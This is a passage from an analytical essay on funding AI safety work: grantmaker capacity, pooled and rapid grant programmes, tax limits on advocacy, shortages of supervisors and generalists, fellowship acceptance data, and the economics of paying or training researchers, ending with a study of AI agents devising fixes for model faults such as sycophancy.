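Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, also questioned the shortage of grantmakers. He assumed about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If an organisation has about ten staff, each grantmaker would look after only about three organisations, and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low and that the comparison should be with everyone who could work on AI safety if paid to. Starting organisations draws such people in. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and thought a surplus of money might be a reason for some grantmakers to do AI safety work themselves.

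I think the disagreement comes down to whether active grantmaking works.

Aaron Scher commented in July that a funder with plenty of money and few strong applicants doesn't need more people to read applications. More people would help only if they could get good organisations started, and he had seen no evidence to justify confidence that they could. Muehlhauser reported strong success but named no results in the post. Two recent attempts, Resolution and Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians, are too new to judge.

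Coefficient Giving extended its May hiring deadline because too few people had applied, then told rejected candidates that it had received over 1,500 applications. As with other employers, a high rejection rate doesn't disprove a shortage. Muehlhauser said that new graduates had done well on his team, but that it could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers. In September, Coefficient Giving said that it was hiring aggressively, but by 15 October, as Manifund noted, its careers page listed no open roles. It may simply have finished a hiring round, or it may be short of people to train and manage new grantmakers, in which case more applications won't help.

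A vacancy also costs less than the money left unspent, because most of that money gets spent later. Suppose a new grantmaker would move $30 million, colleagues would have made $10 million of those grants anyway, and a dollar spent next year achieves 80% as much as one spent now. The vacancy then delays $20 million and costs the equivalent of $4 million, which is still many times a salary. Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI within two or three years would estimate a higher cost, and any opportunity that disappears in the meantime is lost completely.

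### Faster approvals

Coefficient Giving has tried to get more out of its existing staff. It has shortened its grant investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It also makes bigger grants. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. In September it handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, with money to run it.

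Approving grants faster may let through bad ones, and nobody will know for some time whether it has. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less instead of hiring more people. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker there, replied in June that, as far as he could tell, funders across the field were already demanding less rigour than a year earlier.

### Pooled evaluators

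The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses its grants without relying on full-time grantmakers. Each of its recommenders estimates how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. Software then simulates how the money would be divided, depending on how much weight the funders give each recommender. An applicant can do well if only one recommender is very enthusiastic, so disagreement is less of an obstacle than it would be in a committee that needs consensus.

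The 2026 round recommended far more money than the organisers had planned, but it was slow. They had expected $14 million to $28 million, and the total was $63.13 million across 115 grants, up from $34.33 million across 88 grants in 2025. About half of the 2026 money, $31.22 million, came through the "Freedom" track, one of three themed parts of the round; the estimate for that track was $2 million to $4 million. Applications closed on 22 April, and the results came out on 30 September, more than five months later. The head of the company that runs the rounds acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and said the company hadn't processed some recommended applications. The company had also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals, and later had to correct the impression that they could veto grants.

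The fund offers Speculation Grants to applicants who can't wait five months. About 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve a grant without waiting for the main round. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began.

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, is meant to keep the pooled evaluators but remove the delay. It uses a redesigned version of the same method and imports applications from several other funders, so applicants don't have to repeat their answers. Donors pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, and 2 percentage points of that go to the evaluators. At the full rate, $45 million of grants would pay its 15 evaluators an average of about $60,000 each, though large donors pay a lower rate. Invited "direct grantors" can also make immediate grants, which the next round can repay.

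The first round was expected to total $15–25 million but grew to about $45 million. Applications closed on 23 August, and recommendations were due around 23 October. As of 1 November, Manifund had found no published results, although at least one grantee had announced its award. Lightcone Commons hopes to hold a round every month and cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. It hasn't yet shown that it can, and monthly rounds would need evaluators who keep giving up their time.

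### Small rapid grants

BlueDot has the quickest route for small sums. Its Rapid Grants pay up to $20,000. The form takes about 15 minutes, and a decision comes in five days on average. Decisions on its Career Transition Grants, which pay up to $200,000, take 12 days. By 1 November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,181 rapid grants worth $3.5 million and 95 career grants worth $5.65 million, nearly all of them that year. In the second half of October it was making more than six grants a day.

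Those grants total $9.15 million, about 0.5% of the money expected from the 13 funders in 2026. Small grants can't clear a backlog of hundreds of millions of dollars, but they can give many people a first chance to do AI safety work, some of whom may later run organisations that can use larger sums.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to do much of this. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, usually in 100 to 200 grants, but only $1.2 million in 20 grants in 2025. In August 2026 it closed with about $3.7 million unspent. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. About $2.8 million of that money was to go to existing applicants and a few other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. This is the clearest case of money going unspent while applicants waited, and more donations would not have fixed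 it.

Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time member of staff. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund is betting that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organisations to use it. It wants to make early grants quickly and accept that some will fail. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. None of the fund's grants were public by November, and its application form warned that replies might take longer than the stated six to eight weeks.

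### Where small projects still lack money

In July 2026, grantmaking.ai, a small programme under Manifund, gave away $1 million from one donor, Anton Makiievskyi. It received 581 applications. Reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, but the money ran out after 33 grants averaging $30,303. If all 33 were among the endorsed projects, another 58 were endorsed but received no grant. Funding them at the same average would have cost about $1.76 million, less than 0.1% of what the large funders expected to commit that year.

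The reviewers had done their work in this round, and the limit was money. A quick review's endorsement doesn't prove that a project deserved funding, and some of the 58 may have found money since, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai. Still, someone with $30,000 to give could start with that list and spend very little of their own time on grantmaking.

Other small rounds ran short of both money and time. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a programme supporting all kinds of causes funded 42 of 654 applicants. The organiser turned down some good ideas for lack of money and others because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth. A larger budget would have helped only the first group.

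### Why advocacy is harder to fund

US tax law restricts who can pay for political work. An American charity can lobby only within limits and can't support candidates at all. Another type of nonprofit, known as a "c4" after section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, can lobby without limit, but its donors get no tax deduction. Private foundations face tighter restrictions than ordinary charities. As a result, much of the money in the table can't easily go to lobbying.

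The deduction also makes it cheaper for individuals to give to a charity than to a c4. For a donor in the top tax bracket who saves 35 cents in federal tax on each dollar, a $1 million gift to a charity costs $650,000. At the same personal cost, the donor could give a c4 only $650,000. Ignoring state taxes and other details, the c4 would have to achieve about 1.54 times as much per dollar to be the better choice.

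Some donors think it easily meets that standard. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), by an individual donor, argues that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research. In a discussion from October 2025, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, Zach Stein-Perlman favoured giving the AI Policy Network more money even though it already had funding for most of 2026. He thought some donations to politicians and political action committees looked five times as effective as donations to the best 501(c)(4)s, but he gave no calculation for that figure. Such political donations are also public and more complicated to make.

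Lobbying spending supports the claim that safety groups have far less money than the companies they hope to regulate. The Center for AI Safety's political arm spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI spent $2.99 million. But a donor can't infer from a smaller budget what another dollar would achieve, and some groups are well funded. Americans for Responsible Innovation probably spends over $20 million a year. The two recommendations above predate the rapid growth in giving during 2026, so a donor should ask a c4 what it has raised since then and what it would do with more.

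Besides facing legal limits, funders worry about their reputations and about advocacy that backfires. The company behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, for example, won't recommend money for work that it expects to inflame public debate about AI. Individual donors can judge that risk for themselves, and they can give to a c4 without a foundation's legal restrictions. Advocacy is therefore one of the few areas where a modest private gift can pay for something that a billion-dollar funder may be unable to support.

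## Finding out which people are missing

Most AI safety funding pays for people, so a donor also needs to know which people employers can't find. The evidence consists of workforce counts, employer surveys and interviews, and application figures for training programmes. It suggests a shortage of people who can supervise or manage others, although much of it comes from organisations that train or place staff.

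### Counting the workforce

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). About 300 did technical research and 100 did other work, such as policy and advocacy. In September 2025 he published new estimates of 600 for technical research and 500 for other work, or 1,100 in total.

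For the 2025 count, McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated from their websites how many people at each worked on safety. His technical list has 70 entries. The largest is the UK AI Security Institute, with 50 people, and 39 entries have five people or fewer. Many of these small entries are start-ups or professors' research groups.

An academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people doing AI safety work. The method leaves out researchers who spend only part of their time on safety, and it can miss whole groups in China or at university centres that call their subject "responsible AI". McAleese agreed. The academic expected the missing people to outnumber the staff at the listed organisations who work on other things.

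McAleese's growth figures are less reliable than his totals, because he changed how he counted. In 2022, after readers questioned his numbers, he settled on five people for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In 2025 he listed 25. A staff member commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI, which would be about six of the 25 people. The 2025 list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

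Estimates for 2026 are rougher. If the total kept growing as it did from 2022 to 2025, it would reach about 1,540. That is a little above the 1,400 that Marcus Abramovitch assumed when he questioned the shortage of grantmakers. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run AI safety talent programmes, wrote in April 2026 of "a few thousand researchers" and a few hundred people in other jobs. They didn't explain how they got those numbers, which may include many of the people McAleese leaves out.

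None of these counts measures how experienced people are. A field of 1,100 people would have very different needs if 300 of them were capable supervisors than if only 50 were. A donor can't tell from McAleese's list which number is closer to the truth, so someone has to ask employers.

### What employers said in 2017 and 2018

80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruism organisations to rate, from 0 to 4, how much a lack of talent and a lack of funding held their organisations back. In *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), the ratings were 2.5 for talent and 1.2 for funding. In the *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018), they were 2.8 and 1.5.

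In 2017, 80,000 Hours also asked how much more good each organisation could do over three years with twice the funding, or with twice as many applicants of the same quality. Only 18 people answered. Their average answers were 28% for funding and 49% for applicants when larger organisations were given more weight, and 36% and 48% when every answer counted equally. Extra money was therefore worth less to the larger organisations, while extra applicants were worth about the same to organisations of any size.

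The most widely quoted results were the monetary values that leaders placed on their staff. 80,000 Hours asked leaders how much money they would need to receive today to make up for a typical recent hire doing no work, for them or anyone else, for three years.

| Recent hire | Median, 2017 | Median, 2018 | Middle 80% of answers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $1 million | $3 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
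| Junior | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

80,000 Hours later advised readers not to put much weight on these figures. Respondents had answered quickly, and some had probably seen the previous year's results. The median for a senior hire tripled in a year while the average fell from $8.2 million to $7.4 million, which suggests that estimates based on a few dozen hurried answers aren't very precise.

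A bigger problem is that the question was about someone who had already worked out well. Suppose such an employee is worth $3 million over three years, and finding another takes $600,000 worth of managers' time for recruitment and training. The new person has a 40% chance of doing equally well and a 60% chance of contributing nothing. The expected value of trying to hire is $1.2 million (40% of $3 million) minus $600,000, or $600,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how an organisation can value its last hire at $3 million and still be in no hurry to hire again.

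The answers also depend on how useful extra money is. If another dollar in donations would do only as much good as 20 cents of the organisation's current spending, it would take $3 million to replace an employee who does $600,000 worth of good. The answers would probably be larger still after the funding growth of 2026, even if no employee had become more productive.

These surveys covered the whole of effective altruism, and only five of the 37 people who took part in 2018 came from organisations that worked mainly on AI. One question was directly about AI safety: how much should Open Philanthropy pay to add someone who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute? The median answer from 18 respondents was $2.5 million, but they may have had quite different ideas about what the money would otherwise pay for.

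Later surveys have had even fewer respondents. Twenty-five people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders answered the full version of Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, and seven organisations answered a shorter version.

### The shortage of supervisors

The 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025 are more useful here because they were about AI safety. John Teichman conducted and analysed all of them and wrote the report. He spoke mostly to founders, hiring managers and people who lead teams or programmes, at organisations that MATS chose from its own knowledge of the field. Most of the interviews were about technical work. MATS described the result as a synthesis of impressions and didn't say how many interviewees held each view.

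The main finding, that too few senior people can supervise juniors, helps to explain how employers choose staff. An employer with no supervision to spare will only hire people who can work independently from the start. A bad hire would use up supervision time the employer doesn't have, so employers want to hear from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate. They give this more weight than qualifications, interviews or even publications. A newcomer without such a contact struggles to get a job where they could learn to supervise others, so the shortage can keep itself going.

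Fellowships help because a mentor can watch someone work for several months. Some employers said three months was still too short to tell who could work independently and who needed close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

Employers now most want researchers who can quickly run experiments within an existing line of research. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. A training programme that copies today's job advertisements could therefore produce too many researchers whose main skill is running experiments.

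Teichman also found that internal limits on staff numbers stopped some larger organisations from growing, even though they had room to. Neither a donation nor a better applicant would remove those limits.

The missing skills are different in policy. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make a rule. People mostly learn this by working in government. Jobs may also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a move to Washington or Brussels, so a large international pool of applicants can contain very few eligible people. MATS did fewer interviews on governance, and policy organisations publish little about their hiring.

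Information security may be another gap. The 2026 review of hiring material cites an analysis in which nearly half the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills, yet very few programmes train people for this work.

MATS has an interest in how people read these interviews, since it trains newcomers and asked for donations at the end of its report. I find the main finding more credible because it isn't especially convenient for MATS, which would rather say that employers are waiting for the junior researchers it trains. Some of the recommendations are more convenient, such as having fellowships give employers a standard evaluation of each fellow. A reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up and was told that nobody had formally checked.

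MATS's mentor figures complicate the finding. It accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who offered for winter 2026. Plenty of people are evidently willing to supervise a fellow, although MATS may have doubted the ability of many it turned away. Mentoring is also a much smaller commitment than managing an employee, because each fellowship lasts only months and MATS had about 100 mentors for roughly 120 fellows in summer 2026. The shortage is best understood as a lack of people whom employers trust to manage junior staff year after year.

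### What application figures show

*How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* (2026) notes that there are far more applicants than places. According to the hiring review, whose author had researched the subject but not yet published the results, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS accepts somewhat more, though its rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a rate of 5.7% for summer 2026.

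| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the stage of applying to mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The biggest cut came before mentors reviewed anyone, when a language model graded the applications and 1,187 people went no further. Mentors ranked 189 people, 63 of whom went on a waiting list. MATS could presumably have made 50% more offers while still choosing only people its mentors had considered worth ranking. The figures can't show how many of the 1,187 would have done well.

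People who know the MATS programme disagree about whether it selects for the right things. MATS says coding scores, mentor ratings and job placements have consistently improved. A critic who hires for Lightcone, a nonprofit that supports the field, thinks that recent fellows may be better at machine learning but that many can't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. A programme can become more selective without supplying enough of the people a particular employer wants.

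Acceptance rates also make the competition look worse than it is, because many people apply to several programmes. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) reported spending 22 hours on an application to MATS and recommended reusing the general part, since most fellowships ask similar questions. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same ten programmes, with 30 places each. Each programme accepts 3% of its applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 30% of the people get in.

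Many fellowships still accept fewer people than they have room for, according to the same unpublished research. They may not have enough applicants who can work with little help, which would fit what employers told MATS. They may also be overlooking good people, especially when a small team has thousands of applications to read. Programmes could test for this by admitting some borderline applicants by lottery and comparing their later work with that of other fellows.

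Despite these low acceptance rates, the number of fellows is very large for such a small field. The 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected in 2026 are about twice the number of people in McAleese's 2025 count. If 2,000 of them looked for work at the 68 technical organisations he listed as active, each organisation would have to hire 29 on average to employ them all, and more than half of those organisations have five staff or fewer.

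It is less clear what fellows do afterwards. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 former fellows and gives a preliminary estimate that 80% now work in AI safety. Its author later explained that this was a quick judgment by eye, without a formal definition of AI safety work. MATS reports the same share for its pre-2025 participants, but it is one of the most prestigious programmes, and short or remote ones may do worse.

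If 80% of the 2026 fellows stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, whereas McAleese's total grew by about 700 in three years. Part of the difference is that some people attend more than one fellowship. In the data on former fellows, the ten most common pairs of programmes account for 77 overlaps, including 13 between MATS and SPAR, a part-time remote programme. Some fellows already had AI safety jobs, and others went to employers that McAleese doesn't count. Even so, it would be a mistake to apply a placement rate from earlier, smaller cohorts to the much larger ones of 2026.

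The number of fellowship places is still growing. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, and OpenAI began a pilot programme in September 2026 in which its staff work with outside researchers. If supervisors really are scarce, the extra places will increase competition for junior jobs unless some of the new fellows can soon supervise others or start organisations that can employ other researchers.

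### Are generalists scarcer than researchers?

Kairos and Constellation argue that generalists are the hardest people to find. By generalists they mean people who run programmes, operations and organisations, including founders, recruiters and grantmakers. They base their claim on two years of running talent programmes, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

They report that an advertisement for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for other work may attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five qualified ones. They also counted about 20 research fellowships and only seven for other kinds of work, which would train around 300 people in 2026. A newcomer who wants to do research can follow clear steps from an introductory course to a junior job, but someone who wants to run a programme usually has to organise a good university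 group and hope that an employer notices.

The comparison of applicants depends heavily on what "qualified" means. Kairos and Constellation require general competence, strong commitment to the mission and meaningful knowledge of AI safety. An experienced manager from a hospital or a government department would often lack that knowledge. The two organizations accept that employers can hire such people for finance, legal and personnel work, but think that someone running a fellowship needs to know the field well.

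Employers disagree about how long it takes to learn about AI safety. One organisation hired a senior professional who had no AI safety experience but learned enough within weeks and was very effective. Opinions differ most about research managers, who oversee researchers' projects and progress. Some employers think an outsider would struggle in that job, while others care more about management experience. An employer that can't find a qualified generalist could therefore try dropping the requirement for AI safety knowledge for at least one vacancy before concluding there is nobody to hire.

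The gap in training places is also weaker evidence than it looks. There are 300 generalist fellows for every 2,000 to 2,500 researchers, or about one for every seven or eight. Kairos and Constellation roughly describe the current workforce as a few hundred generalists and a few thousand researchers, which is a similar ratio, so the fellowships may just reproduce the existing mix. We can't show that this leaves too few generalists without knowing what mix organisations need, which nobody has measured.

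Like MATS, the two organisations were describing a market they operate in. They used their post to announce a new residency for 15 to 30 generalists and invite applications. They said they weren't making a strong claim about whether generalists or researchers have more impact, but called a lack of generalists the binding constraint.

Older evidence supports part of their case. When 80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2018 what their organisations would need more of over the next five years, operations and management each got 20 votes, and expertise in machine learning or AI got 11. In 2017, only 10 people had chosen operations. The need has come up repeatedly, but opinions about its size can change quickly.

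The evidence for a shortage of founders is weaker. Leaders complain that founders are hard to find, and MATS added a track for founding organisations and field-building in autumn 2026. But MATS also reports that about 10% of its fellows from before 2025 have founded an AI safety organisation. The hiring review found no solid data on how many new organisations start each year or how many survive, and it found no incubator complaining that it lacked promising founders.

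The shortages of generalists and supervisors may largely be the same shortage. The senior researcher in the earlier example spends 15 hours a week on hiring, grant reports and meetings, and five on each newcomer. If an operations manager took over ten of those 15 hours, the researcher could supervise two more newcomers without doing less research. An operations manager who did this for five researchers would make room for ten more newcomers, while one extra senior researcher would supervise only four. The result depends on how much of this work a researcher can hand over, and no employer has published figures on that.

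If this is right, an employer who reports a lack of supervisors may get more from hiring an operations manager than from competing for another senior researcher. A good research manager could help more directly, by taking on some of the supervision without having to be an outstanding researcher.

### Why the sources agree

These sources agree partly because they draw on one another. MATS gave McAleese data on AI safety organisations for his count. Most of the hiring review draws on a few organisations, including MATS and Coefficient Giving, which helps to fund MATS. People from both also commented on a draft of the review. A claim that appears in all of these sources therefore amounts to perhaps one or two independent observations.

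Published accounts of hiring are also biased towards organisations that struggle to hire. An organisation that has failed to fill a job for six months has more reason to write about it than one that hired a good operations manager through a friend. One small research organisation hired a good operations manager this way in 2026, and its leader no longer considered operations hiring a major problem.

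A donor can get better evidence by asking a dozen employers how long their most recent vacancy in the relevant kind of work stayed open and how many applicants passed the work test. The donor can also ask whether anyone would have had time to supervise another good junior, had one been available at no cost. Fellowships could add the most useful missing figure by reporting, with a clear definition, how many of their 2026 fellows have a paid AI safety job a year later. If most do, the shortage of supervisors is milder than employers say, but if few do, it would be hard to justify funding more junior places.

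## Testing whether money can buy more researcher time

If an employer can fill a vacancy by offering higher pay, its staff shortage is due to a lack of money. Donors may also be able to increase researcher time by funding training for newcomers, or computing for AI agents that do some of the work. Economists studied how pay affects the supply of scientists long before AI safety had large donors. Whether AI agents can do the research is a newer question, and two studies from 2026 give quite different answers.

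### What a raise costs

In the 80,000 Hours example, where ten staff all get a 10% raise to attract an eleventh, the new hire costs 2.1 times the old salary. The cost per hire is higher in a larger organisation, but it falls quickly if the same raise attracts more than one person.

| Existing staff | Cost per hire if a 10% raise attracts one person | Two people | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 old salaries | 1.6 | 1.3 |
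| 50 | 6.1 old salaries | 3.6 | 2.1 |

A general raise is therefore an expensive way for a large organisation to fill one job, but a cheap way for a small one to grow by half. The costs in the table are slightly too high, because some existing staff might have left without the raise. An employer can also raise pay for one role only. 80,000 Hours thought employers should seriously consider this for jobs they can't fill. It also warned that higher pay won't remove search costs or a long training period, and can attract people who want the job for the wrong reasons.

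Some pay outside the AI companies is already high, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advertisement for engineers showed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that they paid safety researchers $150 an hour for a study at Anthropic, which would come to $300,000 over a 2,000-hour year.

AI companies usually add shares to the salary, so comparing base salaries alone can understate the gap between company and nonprofit pay. If a nonprofit pays ten researchers $300,000 each and hires an eleventh by matching a company package worth $700,000 (an invented figure), that adds $700,000 a year to its $3 million payroll. Paying all eleven that much would add $4.7 million. A donor can find out the real gap by asking a nonprofit about the last few offers that candidates declined, what they accepted instead, and how much of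 that was in shares.

A researcher may also give up company pay to start a project. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to look for founders of ambitious AI safety projects, particularly among staff at the leading AI companies. Making an offer to one founder doesn't oblige anyone to raise their colleagues' salaries.

### When every employer raises pay

Raising pay can bring one employer more researchers without increasing the number in the field. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, started from the fact that spending on researchers equals the number of researchers times their average wage. If the number is fixed, extra spending can only raise the wage. Each subsidized firm expects to hire more scientists, but they can't all do so.

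Suppose AI safety employers have 200 senior researchers at $300,000 each, and donors raise the salary budget from $60 million to $90 million. If no one new joins, average pay rises to $450,000 and the field gets no extra work. If 20 more researchers join, average pay rises to about $409,000. The money will pay for 100 more researchers only if the field can attract them all at the old salary.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this by comparing changes in government research spending with scientists' and engineers' wages in the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. Romer reports the figures for the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. By Goolsbee's estimates, this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. According to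 *Rerouting the pork barrel*, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, didn't get these raises, which makes it less likely that pay was simply rising across all engineering fields.

If spending on physicists also rose by 11%, a wage increase of 6.2% would leave enough for only about 4.5% more work. This calculation is rough because not all physicists depended on federal money. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50% too high. He also found that subsidies harm employers who don't receive them, because they have to pay the higher wages too.

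AI safety is a tiny field compared with the number of people who can program and train models, so its employers can hire more juniors without raising the wage for machine-learning engineers. Goolsbee's result is more worrying for hiring senior researchers, because there are few of them, training more takes years, and the largest funder is encouraging many of its grantees to raise pay at once. Universities and government institutes that can't match those salaries could lose staff.

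A government that wants more research overall gains little when a physicist moves between laboratories, but a safety donor may want that kind of move. Someone who leaves a company's product team to work on AI control adds to the safety field even if the total number of researchers stays the same. If they instead move from a company's safety team to a nonprofit, they add only the difference between what they achieve in the two jobs.

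Higher pay can work within a single hiring round if a suitable candidate exists and money is stopping them from taking the job. Donors can check whether it is still working by comparing growth in grantees' payrolls and headcount and asking where the new staff came from. If payrolls are growing much faster than headcount, or nearly all new senior staff come from other safety employers, further raises are mostly moving the same people between employers.

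### Paying researchers to change subject

Donors can also pay researchers to change topics without changing jobs. The best evidence comes from Kyle Myers, who studied calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each call set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers (2019), *Scientist led or mission oriented*, describes two separate tests.

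One study compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning NIH funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years.

In the other, he compared scientists' decisions about whether to apply with the money on offer and how similar the topic was to their earlier papers. He used this to infer how much grant money would make up for a given change of direction. A 30% change, which was common in the data, required about $4 million in expected funding, more than any of the NIH's usual grants. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft, in which a change of one standard deviation required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

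Scientists responded to money, but much more to whether the topic was familiar. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The $4 million is a research budget, not personal income for the scientist, so the funder gets research in return. In the published article, *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) also found that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

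Changing research topics probably costs less in AI than in biology. A biologist may need different equipment and staff to study a new disease, while a machine-learning researcher can often study deception with the same chips and much of the same code. But AI safety also tries to recruit from more distant fields, and Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians will be a harder test of whether money can draw researchers in. A funder with a fixed budget would do well to look first for people in closely related areas, such as computer security or the reliability of models, before offering larger sums to people in more distant ones.

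Myers was surprised that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. BlueDot's Career Transition Grants, which pay individuals to move into AI safety, come close to what he had in mind.

Grants for a new topic can change what someone publishes within a year or two. A change that lasts four years may be enough for a donor who expects the crucial decisions about AI soon, but it won't be enough for one who wants supervisors who will stay in the field. The clearest warning sign is that a grantee has relabelled old work. Romer describes a similar problem with a US tax credit for research, where the authorities rejected 20 to 30% of the spending that firms claimed each year. A funder can check for relabelling by comparing a grantee's new papers with their earlier ones, and can check again after the grant ends.

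### Training more people

Romer proposed increasing the supply of scientists. He argued that the US government had spent two decades subsidising demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them. Many students who intended to study science or engineering ended up with other degrees. Students can't respond to high wages unless they know about them, but when his research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, none provided figures on what their graduates earned. Seven of ten business schools did so in their first reply.

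Funding more fellowships may produce more scientists than there are good jobs for, as happened when US universities expanded their doctoral programs. From 1986 to 1995, the number of doctorates they awarded each year in natural sciences and engineering rose from about 12,500 to 19,000. Students from abroad accounted for roughly 4,500 of the additional 6,500. Job prospects for new graduates generally got worse, and in some fields more of them ended up in temporary research posts that didn't lead to better jobs.

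AI safety fellowships can also recruit worldwide, and they take months instead of years. The second half of this story could easily happen again if employers have no one to supervise the graduates.

The cost of adding one researcher depends on what the fellows would have done otherwise. BlueDot's first 95 Career Transition Grants averaged about $59,500, excluding the cost of selecting and mentoring recipients. Suppose a fellowship costs $60,000 per person and 80% of fellows later work in AI safety, based on the preliminary estimate for former research fellows. The table shows how the cost per additional researcher changes with the share who would have entered the field anyway.

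| Would have entered anyway | Added by the fellowship | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | $100,000 |
| 40% | 40% | $150,000 |
| 60% | 20% | $300,000 |
| 70% | 10% | $600,000 |

Very selective programmes are the most likely to be near the bottom of the table, because they choose people who already have research experience and could have found another way into the field. A high placement rate may therefore reflect whom a programme admits more than what it teaches. But a fellowship can also make a researcher better or get them started a year earlier, and the table doesn't count either benefit.

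Programmes could narrow this down by tracking the people they nearly admitted. MATS, for example, could compare the 126 people who received offers for summer 2026 with the 63 on its waiting list. If 80% of those with offers were working in AI safety a year later, compared with 70% of those who stayed on the waiting list, the fellowship would seem to have added ten percentage points. But with groups this small, the margin of error would be about 13 points in either direction, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts. The people with offers were also presumably stronger to begin with. Myers avoided that problem by comparing proposals of equal quality, and a programme could similarly compare applicants with nearly identical ratings.

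Training relieves a shortage of junior researchers within months. It takes years to do much about a shortage of supervisors, and it uses some of existing supervisors' time in the meantime. When training stops working, the first sign will probably be fellows going from one programme to the next because they can't find jobs. Placement rates would then fall, probably first in the programmes that have grown fastest.

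### Buying computing instead

Romer considered the objection that research money can also buy equipment, which isn't scarce in the way researchers are. He gave it little weight because equipment made up only 5 to 7% of university research spending, and a government that wanted more of it could subsidise it directly. The objection is stronger in AI safety, where experiments can use a lot of computing power and a group can usually rent more of it much sooner than it can train a researcher.

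More chips help a researcher who is waiting for experiments to finish. If AI agents can design and run the experiments, computing could also replace some of the researcher's work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on ten faults that can already be measured, including deception, in which a model states something it knows to be false, and sycophancy, in which it goes along with a user's mistaken belief.

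For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a way to retrain a small model, and wrote down the plan before seeing any score. A separate program then approved the code. Training took about half an hour on one chip, and another program scored the retrained model on three to five tests. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

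For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

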